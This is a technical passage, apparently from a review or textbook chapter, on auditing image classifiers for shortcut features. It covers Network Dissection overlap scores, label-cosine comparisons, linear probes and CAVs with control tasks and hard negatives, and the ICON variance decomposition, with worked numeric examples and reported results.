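Similar rankings are only a correlation, but Achara and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence. They reduced the influence of the suspect regions and increased that of the regions that mattered for the task, just before the trained network pools its last feature maps. The face network's accuracy on its worst combination of sex and hair colour rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps, it stayed at about 21% on average. On the X-rays, the same step raised the worst accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and it didn't help at all with a second CNN design. These results are good evidence that the face network relied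 on the regions OSCAR identified, but weak evidence that the X-ray networks did.

OSCAR has practical limits too. The auditor has to name the suspected attribute in advance and have enough data to train a balanced network. The images have to be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in every image. Because the ranking summarizes the whole test set, it can miss a shortcut that appears in only some images, like the copyright tag.

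### From the network's answers to its features

If a network passes a removal test, its score for *keyboard* doesn't depend mainly on the companions that the researchers removed. In most CNNs, that score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so the combination of features that the network uses for its answer responds mainly to something other than the monitor. Accuracy alone can't establish this. But the test doesn't show what single channels encode, or what earlier layers encode, where the information may take a quite different form.

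This kind of test also doesn't show what the combination does respond to. The Fisher vector classifier recognized sheep largely by the texture of their wool and ignored their outline. A classifier that used only wool would pass every test that removed the grass, the fence or the farmer, but would fail to recognize a shorn sheep. Researchers would have to alter the animal itself to detect this flaw, much as auditors of bird classifiers cover one part of the bird at a time.

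Failing a test also doesn't show whether the features encode the concept. Suppose the last layer has one channel that detects keyboards perfectly, with value k, and another that detects monitors perfectly, with value m, each 0 or 1. If the network's keyboard score is k + 3m − 2, removing the keyboard from an image of a desk with both gives a score of 1, while removing the monitor gives −1. The network violates the inequality even though one channel encodes the concept exactly. With the score 3k + m − 2, the same two channels pass. The failure comes from how the network combines its features, so engineers could correct it without changing the features.

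Achara and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. A linear probe could recover a person's sex almost equally well from the skewed face network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (AUC 0.972), but only the skewed network failed badly on blond men and on women with other hair colours.

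## Matching units and label directions to concepts

To find out what a network's channels respond to, researchers can compare them with annotations people have already made, such as outlines of objects or judgements that two labels are unrelated.

### Overlap with a human-drawn outline

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored every channel in a layer by how well it outlines a known concept. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. The procedure for a channel k and a concept c is as follows:

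1. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, filling in values between the original grid points.
3. Highlight the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. Call this region M.
4. Compare M with L, the pixels that people marked as showing the concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

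IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images with labels in the same category as c. Bau and colleagues count the channel as a detector for c if the IoU exceeds 0.04 and name it after its best-matching concept.

Suppose the 1,000 invented photographs of rooms have 10,000 pixels each, and each of the 100 keyboards covers 800 pixels. A channel highlights 0.5% of the pixels, or 50,000, and keyboards cover 80,000. If 30,000 of the highlighted pixels fall on keyboards, the union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 30,000 = 100,000 and the IoU is 0.30. Few channels in real networks score higher. But an overlap of just over 5,000 pixels would also pass the cutoff, even though about 90% of the highlighted area would lie on other things. The cutoff is still well above chance, because 50,000 pixels scattered at random would give an IoU of about 0.003.

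This score separates some concepts that accuracy can't. A channel that detects monitors predicts the keyboard label well, but it highlights the wrong pixels. The score is less useful when a proxy occupies the same pixels as the concept, as wool does on a sheep. One channel that Bau and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, another CNN, responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. Another channel's automatic label was "crosswalk", but people described the channel as "horizontal lines".

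IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active on the dogs and the cat. If we checked only the pictures that activate it, "animal" would fit as well as "pet". IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog". Of the 18 measures they tested, IoU was one of five that reliably changed when they deleted half of a concept's labels or added false ones.

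People agreed with many of the automatic labels, especially in later layers. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 channels. They judged 71% of the Network Dissection labels for those channels to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

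### Single channels and random mixtures

Any weighted combination of channels gives a feature map too, so Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels match concepts better than random combinations do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the scene network's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same answers.

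After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. So the original channels matched human concepts much better than random mixtures did. But with the next layer adjusted, the rotated network has exactly the same accuracy as the original, so accuracy can't show whether single channels match concepts.

Training can teach a network's upper layers to use rotated channels almost as well as the original ones. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) froze the convolutional layers of a similar network and retrained the layers above them, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

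Training and architecture choices also changed how many units matched concepts, with little effect on accuracy. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors after adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A version with three times as many channels in the last convolutional layer and no fully connected layers had many more detectors but was about half a percentage point less accurate. Across a wider range of networks, though, those with more object detectors also tended to have features that worked better on a new classification task. Accuracy and the number of matching channels are therefore related, but too loosely for either to be used as a measure of the other.

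### Concepts spread over several channels

The rotation also shows that a low overlap score is weak evidence that a concept is missing, since most of the matches disappeared even though all the information was still there. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify a group of channels that jointly represent a concept.

For example, suppose one channel responds equally to keyboards and window blinds, and another responds equally to keyboards and radiators. Suppose also that keyboards cover 80,000 pixels, and that blinds and radiators each cover twenty times that area. If each channel's top 50,000 pixels are spread evenly over the things it responds to, its IoU with *keyboard* is only about 0.02. But the sum of the two channels is twice as high on keyboards as on anything else, so its top 50,000 pixels all fall on keyboards, giving an IoU of 50,000/80,000, or about 0.63.

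A score can also be low because Broden lacks the concept, as it lacks "the corner of a room", or because the channel detects something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. The 0.5% threshold also limits the score for large things. If walls cover 30% of the total image area, even a perfect wall detector highlights only a sixtieth of the wall area, and its IoU is about 0.017. A looser threshold would raise that score, but when Zhou and colleagues loosened it, the best match for both a horse channel and a painting channel became the colour brown.

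Later researchers looked for combinations of channels that match concepts better than single channels do. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, studied 256 channels in an early layer of a 50-layer CNN. They grouped similar activation patterns and used each group to define a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels. They scored each direction by the similarity among the five images that activated it most. On average, the directions scored higher than single channels. Adding two channels together usually lowered the score, but some pairs produced a more coherent set of images than either channel alone.

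This doesn't contradict the rotation experiment, because single channels can be better than random mixtures and still worse than carefully chosen ones. However, Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in untrained networks, so the existence of better directions doesn't show that training put concepts there. Their similarity measure is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. Its agreement with people's choices reached an AUC of 0.71 at best and was worse in later layers.

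Directions can also pass the original overlap test. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports that 407 of the 512 directions learned for an 18-layer CNN exceeded the 0.04 cutoff, covering 269 concepts. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) argues more generally for moving from single units to combinations of units like these, partly because the combinations contributed more to the network's decisions.

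After finding a direction, researchers must still decide what it means. Many now find directions with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of how interpretable those directions are. The measures didn't correlate with one another, or with a test of whether a language model could predict a direction's activations from a verbal description of it.

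In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where a direction would be active in a new image or to describe what the direction represented. Across six networks, how well people did was unrelated to the networks' performance on other tasks. The networks were all vision transformers, which process images in patches, so the result may not apply to CNNs.

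A channel with a high overlap score may also respond to other things. In the first example, the 20,000 highlighted pixels outside the keyboards could all be on blinds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to split such a channel into several, each responding to one concept. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this without concept labels. It takes the image regions that activate a channel most strongly and calculates how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the activation there. It then groups regions with similar contributions and gives each group a new channel with a share of the original weights. The new channels add up exactly to the old one, so splitting a channel doesn't change the network's answers.

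### Comparing two labels inside a network

Network Dissection needs outlines of each concept in the images, which CelebA doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing the features a network uses to predict different labels. If it uses the same features for *smiling* and *black hair*, its prediction of at least one of them probably depends on something unintended.

They first approximated the score for each label i as a weighted sum of the activations x in one convolutional layer:

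Y_i ≈ v_i · x + β_i, where v_i = ρ_i ∘ ν_i

The vector ν_i is the gradient, which measures how a small change in each activation affects the score. The mask ρ_i contains a 0 or 1 for each activation, and ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gradient and the constant β_i differ from image to image, but each label has one mask for the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues chose the mask to keep the approximation close to the real score while selecting few activations.

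They then calculated the cosine between the weight vectors for two labels:

cos(v_i, v_j) = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

A cosine near 1 between two labels' weights means that the same activations push both scores in the same direction, and one near −1 means that they push the scores in opposite directions. If the labels use separate activations, the cosine is 0. For example, with only three activations, for the eyes, mouth and hair, the weights might be (0, 1, 0) for *smiling* and (0, 0, 1) for *black hair*. If both labels also use the eye activation, the weights might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the cosine is 0.36.

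To judge which cosines were suspicious, Zhang and colleagues annotated 597 pairs of face attributes, marking 549 as unrelated and the rest as positively or negatively related. For each kind of relation, they defined a normal distribution from the mean and spread of the network's own cosines. They then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each pair's cosines departed from that distribution. A label's score is the average divergence of its pairs.

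### Lipstick and the planted biases

The labels for lipstick and double chin had two of the four highest divergences, yet the network's error rates on both were below its average of 11.1%. Heatmaps for lipstick showed that features elsewhere on the face raised or lowered the score, which fits the earlier test on two photographs with altered mouths. Those edits are direct evidence that the network relied little on the mouth in those two photographs, but they can't show how common the problem was.

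Zhang and colleagues tested the method more systematically by introducing biases into the training data. They chose ten pairs of attributes from CelebA and ten from SUN, a collection of scene photographs. For each pair, they removed some or all of the training images in which one attribute was present and the other absent, then trained new networks on the rest. Across 70 networks, the divergence usually fell as they put the missing images back, but the size of the effect varied greatly. A small bias between *heavy makeup* and *pointy nose* changed the features a lot, while the network was much less sensitive to a bias between *male* and *oval face*. The strength of the correlation between two labels is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect a network's features.

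In another experiment, they used the divergences to predict where the network would fail. When the cosine between two labels was unexpectedly positive, they predicted errors on images with only one of the two attributes, and picked whichever of those two combinations was rarer. When the cosine was unexpectedly negative, they predicted errors on either images with both attributes or images with neither. They compared this method with one that used only how often the annotations occurred together in training. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the drops in percentage points.

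| Combinations tested | Ordinary images | Predicted failures | Drop | Drop using annotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, top 5 | 73.8 | 40.2 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| Faces, top 25 | 67.1 | 49.2 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Scenes, top 40 | 68.7 | 39.0 | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| Scenes, top 50 | 65.7 | 38.9 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

This is the best evidence for the method, because errors on test images don't depend on which cosine values someone decides are suspicious. On faces, looking inside the network predicted failures much better than looking at the annotations, but on scenes it added little.

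One reason may be that the comparison used activations from AlexNet's first convolutional layer, where the maps show positions most precisely but the filters mainly detect edges. An edge near the bottom of a cropped face photograph is likely to belong to the mouth or chin, while an edge at the same position in a scene could belong to almost anything. The results also provide little evidence about what channels in later layers encode.

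### When the comparison can mislead

The weighted sum describes the network only near a particular image. A CNN's score can be exactly linear while the same units stay active, but a larger change may switch units on or off. Suppose the lipstick score is the larger of two activations, one for red lips and one for rosy cheeks. On a face where they are 1.0 and 0.9, the gradient gives all the weight to the lips. Erasing the lips lowers the score only to 0.9, because the cheek activation is now the larger one. Editing an image can therefore reveal a backup cue that its gradient misses. Averaging gradients over many faces also helps, since the cheeks will have the larger activation on some of them.

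The choice of relations is harder to defend. Neckties and moustaches appear on different parts of the body, but both are more common on men. Shared features count as a flaw if the annotator marks the two as unrelated, but not if the annotator marks them as positively related. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out doubtful pairs, and note that one mistaken relation has little effect on a label with many pairs. But they also list the lack of shared features between *attractive* and *necktie* as a "blind spot", though a network that recognizes neckties without using any features of attractive faces may be working as intended.

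The method also assumes that the network has learned most pairs well, because it takes the expected value from the network's own cosines. If every pair of unrelated labels had a cosine of 0.3, the expected value would also be 0.3, and no pair would stand out. This could happen if one unintended cue, such as signs of a person's sex, affected many labels. Comparing unrelated pairs with zero as well as with their average would reveal this shift, although some of the shift might come from harmless edges that many labels share.

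Even with a sound standard, the comparison can miss a cue that affects only one label. For example, a copyright tag that raises only the horse score doesn't make *horse* unexpectedly similar to any other label.

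## Training a probe and checking what it found

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a copyright tag can look for the tag in the network's activations. The auditor collects photographs with and without the tag, records one layer's activations for each, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. This works for any concept that people can recognize in an image, including those the network has no label for. But a probe can also learn a proxy instead of the concept, as in the example of the orange basketballs.

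### How to train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes to follow how an image network's features change from layer to layer. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe can't change it.
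2. Choose a layer and record its activations. In the last stage of ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, each block outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers per image. The auditor can use all of them, or average each map over its positions and use only 2,048.
3. Fit a logistic regression. If z stands for an image's activations, the probe calculates v·z + b, and the sigmoid function σ turns the result into a probability that the concept is present.
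4. Test the probe on held-out images. If half of them contain the concept, guessing gives 50%.

The fit chooses the weights v and the constant b that minimise this loss:

L(v, b) = −(mean of log σ(v·z + b) over images with the concept) − (mean of log(1 − σ(v·z + b)) over images without it)

The direction of v is the concept activation vector (CAV). The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a poor solution the way training a whole network can.

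Some concepts have more than two values, which lowers the guessing rate. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore compares probes by (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c the guessing rate. By this measure, 60% accuracy on a concept with five values is as good as 75% on a concept with two.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it is trained on. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to recognize ImageNet's classes at different points in ResNet-50. The probes' error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The later layers add no information about the image, but they put the existing information into a form that a linear probe can use.

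For the same reason, the probe has to be simple. A flexible enough probe could learn to recognize lions from the pixels, and its success would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer encodes. Neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina" (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*). But a linear probe may miss information that the network's later layers use, because those layers are not linear.

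Probing the last layer before the scores adds little when the concept is one of the network's own labels. The network's lipstick score, for example, is already a weighted sum of that layer's activations. A probe trained on the same label and the same kind of photographs will do about as well as the network, and it can rely on the same proxies. To learn more than the accuracy figure shows, the auditor needs to probe an earlier layer or use different images or labels.

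### Why a probe fits its training images so easily

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained 148 probes on the last stage of ResNet-50, each for a different kind of object. Each probe was trained on 50 photographs with its object and 50 without, and it classified all 100 correctly.

A probe can almost always fit so few images perfectly. To give each of 100 photographs a chosen score, the weights have to satisfy 100 linear equations. There are 100,352 weights, about a thousand times as many as the equations, so a solution nearly always exists, even if the auditor labels the photographs by tossing a coin. The same is true after averaging each feature map, which leaves 2,048 weights, still about twenty times as many as the equations.

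A perfect fit also leaves the probe's direction partly arbitrary, because many directions separate the training images perfectly and different fitting methods find different ones. Doubling v and b raises the probability the probe gives each correct label, which lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit and only their direction is meaningful. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, while Adam, another common method, finds a noticeably different one.

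Training accuracy is therefore not useful evidence, and the auditor has to rely on held-out images. With 200 of them, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small difference between two probes for the same concept is weak evidence that one is better.

### What an untrained network already contains

A probe's high score on held-out images doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-reading CNN before training it. The probe's error was 8% on the pixels but 2% on features computed with random weights.

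Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this baseline. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, so they could control which properties predicted the label. Linear probes recovered all three properties from untrained networks well above chance. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. In another set, each image showed a large letter built from copies of a small one. Probes on the same untrained layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

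Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to recognize one property while the other two varied independently. Training made the target property easier to decode, unless probes could already decode it perfectly. It made the other two harder to decode, but probes still did so at rates above chance. So if a probe finds colour in a network trained to recognize shapes, it may be detecting information that was already present with random filters and that training partly removed.

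When two properties predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less decodable property of a pair even harder to decode, although it predicted the label perfectly. A network can therefore have high accuracy while suppressing the property that the label names, if an easier one always accompanies it. Decoding both properties from an untrained network is a quick way to guess which will be easier to decode after training.

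Weaker correlations had less effect. When one property determined the label and a second was only correlated with the first, training generally left the second as easy to decode as before or suppressed it. The second property became slightly easier to decode only when the two matched about 90% of the time.

A network may also rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with strings of binary digits. A linear classifier could extract the easy feature, while the difficult one required an exclusive-or. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They recovered the difficult feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. In this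 experiment, successful decoding was good evidence that the network used the difficult feature, but not that it used the easy one.

They also trained a network to output both features, as a multi-label network would. Overall, this network's activations closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy feature, even though the first network also represented the difficult one. An auditor who compares networks by the overall similarity of their activations could easily miss the difficult feature.

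### Shuffled labels and harder negatives

Training a probe on random labels can show how much it achieves by memorizing. The labels need a pattern that carries over to the test images, because if the auditor labels each photograph by tossing a coin, even a probe that memorizes all its training images will score about 50% on new ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore gives every occurrence of a word the same random label. For photographs, the auditor could give all pictures of one room the same random label, and a probe that does well on this task has learned to recognize rooms.

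Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on one layer of the language model ELMo predicted parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on random representations, but with much higher selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control's random tasks are too unlike real language, since the best way to solve them is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes used a random model instead of a trained one. The control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

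Another version is more useful when the auditor suspects a particular proxy. In the invented photographs of rooms, the auditor can shuffle the keyboard labels among the 135 photographs with a monitor, and separately among the 865 without. Each group keeps its share of keyboards, so the presence of a monitor predicts the shuffled labels as accurately as the real ones, at 94.5%. A probe that finds only monitors has a selectivity of zero, and one that finds keyboards perfectly has a selectivity of 5.5 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method on language models, where a probe could score well just by inferring a state's position. All 50 main probes beat a control that kept only position information.

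The choice of images without the concept matters just as much. If the auditor picks 50 photographs without a keyboard at random, only two or three will show a monitor, while 45 of 50 photographs with a keyboard will. A probe that detects only monitors will score about 92.5%. If the auditor instead uses enough hard negatives, which are images that lack the concept but contain objects that usually appear with it, to make monitors equally common in both groups, the same probe scores 50%.

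Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) needed this kind of correction in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, where they probed models that answer questions about diagrams. Some probes for the colour of the shape marked "A" were almost perfect because they reported whatever colour appeared in a patch of the image, whether or not an A was present. The problem disappeared when Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without an A, for which the correct answer was "none".

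### When two concepts share a direction

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to CAVs when concepts occur together. They generated images of several small objects with different colours, shapes and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle.

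The CAVs for *red* and *triangle* showed no positive association with each other in the balanced version and a small one when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always went together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the direction for *red* also meant "not blue" and "not green".

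Such entanglement can mislead an auditor who uses CAVs to measure what affects the output. The usual method is testing with CAVs (TCAV). For each image of a class, it calculates whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the network's score for that class:

S = ∇h(z)·v

Here ∇h(z) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. When only triangles could be red, *red* got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used colour. The CAV for *red* probably got its high score because it also partly pointed towards *triangle*.

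The negative images came from the same kind of data as the network's training images. The overlap could therefore be due to the probe's examples, the network, or both. Training new probes on images that separate the concepts, such as red squares and blue triangles, would help show which. If the overlap disappears, the original examples caused it. If it persists, the network probably represents the two concepts in similar ways.

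TCAV scores can also change sign from one layer to the next. For the class "solid red squares", the concept *cross* had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next, although probes recognized shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. Layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the generated images. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers instead of reporting one.

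A more practical problem appeared in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Probes for medical concepts such as irregular streaks scored only 50% to 65% when the negative examples were random skin images, and 60% to 75% when they were images that doctors had marked as lacking the feature. Probes for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler or dark corners in the picture, scored 80% to 90%. The shortcuts are simpler patterns, so their higher scores don't show that the network relies on rulers more than on streaks.

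### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can do with no examples of its concept. They used photographs from Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for *Network Dissection*. For *horse*, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on other photographs without horses, and keep 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
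3. Train a new probe to separate those 50 false positives from ordinary photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out photographs, half with horses and half without.

Over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the new ones 74%. Photographs without the concept were therefore enough for about three quarters of the ordinary probes' margin over guessing. The two directions for each concept were also similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the directions for *sink* and *toilet*, two objects often found in the same room, was 0.44.

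Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The cosine is weaker support for this than it may seem, because they used the ordinary probe to select the new probe's training images, which makes the two probes' directions more similar whatever they encode. A photograph misclassified as a horse might also show a cow, so the new probe could be detecting legs and hides instead of pastures. But whatever it detects, the new probe can score 74% without training on any example of the concept, so a score in that range can't show that a probe found the concept.

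Pictures of what the directions respond to do suggest that background plays a part. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the direction for *car*, and roads and vegetation appeared in them. They then removed the part of the direction that it shared with the false-positive direction:

v_new = v − (v_fp·v)·v_fp

Both v and v_fp have length 1. Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in the images generated from v_new.

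However, the probes partly captured their concepts. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds. A small step along the *dog* direction raised the score for those classes about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

### Which probes align better with the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment to use alongside ordinary accuracy:

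- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace each test photograph's background with a random image that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that relies on pasture will miss a horse on a beach.
- The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that falls inside the outline of the object. A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each position in the feature maps, so this share is easy to calculate.
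- Augmentation robustness measures how little a harmless change, such as flipping the picture, moves the activations along the CAV. If Δz is the change in activations and v has length 1, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δz|/‖Δz‖.

They compared several ways of finding a direction. One takes the mean activations of images with the concept and subtracts the mean activations of images without it. A segmentation probe learns weights whose contributions match the object's outline. A mixed probe averages the segmentation and ordinary directions. They also trained a pooled version of each, which uses the same weight at every position of a feature map. The table gives averages over five runs.

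| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

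The segmentation probes had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the best hard accuracy and segmentation scores. Pooling improved nearly every result, probably because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so a concept is more likely to correspond to certain channels than to channels at specific positions. Ordinary probes for *building* often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because they were detecting sky, but pooled probes did this much less. Training on more images also improved the ordinary and segmentation probes.

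Even the best hard accuracy is about 61%, not far above guessing. Some of the drop may come from the test pictures, since pasted backgrounds look unnatural and the probes kept the thresholds learned from ordinary photographs. The segmentation score depends on the object's size. A probe with evidence spread evenly over the picture would get a score equal to the object's share of the picture's area, so 0.16 is good for a small object and poor for a building. Segmentation probes are also biased towards surface texture, such as a car's shiny metal.

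Robustness is the least informative of the three. All the probes scored above 0.9 on it, but a random direction would score about 0.997, because in a space of 100,352 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. A high score is therefore little evidence that a probe found its concept, though a low score is still a warning.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

All these probes are decoders, which predict a concept from the activations. Ivanova and colleagues contrast them with encoders, which predict the activations from the concepts. An encoder measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, so it can compare two concepts that are equally decodable.

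*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes ICON, an encoder built for audits. The auditor supplies a layer's activations H for a set of images and a table C of all the annotated concepts and the network's predicted label. ICON puts every column on the same scale, then works in two stages.

The first stage, partial least squares, looks for a combination of activations and a combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It chooses weights u and w, each of length 1, to maximise

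Cov(H·u, C·w)

It then subtracts this pattern from both tables and looks for the next one, stopping when a new pattern explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

The second stage divides each pattern's variance among the concepts. It ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in w and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts H·u. Each concept gets credit only for variance that earlier concepts did not explain. Summing this credit over all patterns gives each concept's share of the layer's variance, and the remainder is the unexplained share. The shares always sum to 1, so they can be compared across layers.

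Suppose a layer has a single activation that responds only to monitors. A keyboard probe on this layer would be 94.5% accurate on the invented rooms. ICON would attribute all the variance to *monitor* and none to *keyboard*, because the keyboard label explains no additional variance once the monitor label is in the regression.

The same rule can hide a real contribution. Suppose the activation is instead the sum of the two labels, on the same scale and with nearly equal weights. The labels have a correlation of about 0.75, so ICON would give about 87% of the variance to whichever label had slightly more weight and 13% to the other. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely. They chose a rule that favours the dominant concept because it produces fewer false alarms.

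#### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small generated images where they knew the correct answer. They created 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. Another 60 had no effect of their own but were correlated with one of the 15, with a coefficient of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They trained 90 CNNs and used the simulation to measure each concept's true share of a layer's variance. They then gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

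Each method's error was half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the true ones, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, ICON's error was 0.15, slightly worse than the 0.14 of a standard regression measure. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to concepts with no effect grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

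An error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the importance was assigned to the wrong concepts. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to probes, because their scores do not measure shares of variance. The 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so the simulation didn't test two correlated concepts that both shape a layer, the case in which ICON's rule is most likely to go wrong.

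#### An artefact the network had never seen

The test on skin images shows more clearly how a probe can mislead. Rane and colleagues took 25,331 photographs of skin conditions from the ISIC 2019 collection and removed the 795 that showed a microscope lens. They trained a CNN, the clean network, on most of the remaining photographs. They then inserted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma photographs in the test set and looked for a representation of it in the network's last two layers.

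Raising the share of melanoma photographs with a lens from 10% to 90% increased the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens also rose, reaching as much as 12% of the total importance over nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. TCAV scores for the lens, calculated with two kinds of CAV, stayed high. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1%.

The lens could be decoded from the network's activations because they contained information about melanoma, and melanoma predicted the lens in the test images. The probe's score was not evidence that the network had learned to use the lens. The score changed when the probe was tested on a different set of images, even though the network stayed the same.

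Rane and colleagues also trained networks with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma photographs. ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from almost zero to 43%, and the accuracy the networks gained from the lens rose to 7 percentage points. Both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma photographs encoded the lens in early layers, but only the clean network filtered it out before the output. Comparing layers can therefore reveal a shortcut that examining a single early layer would miss.

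#### Brain scans and the unexplained share

Other tests supported ICON on brain scans, where nobody knew which concepts the networks used. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data with sex balanced between the groups, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing.

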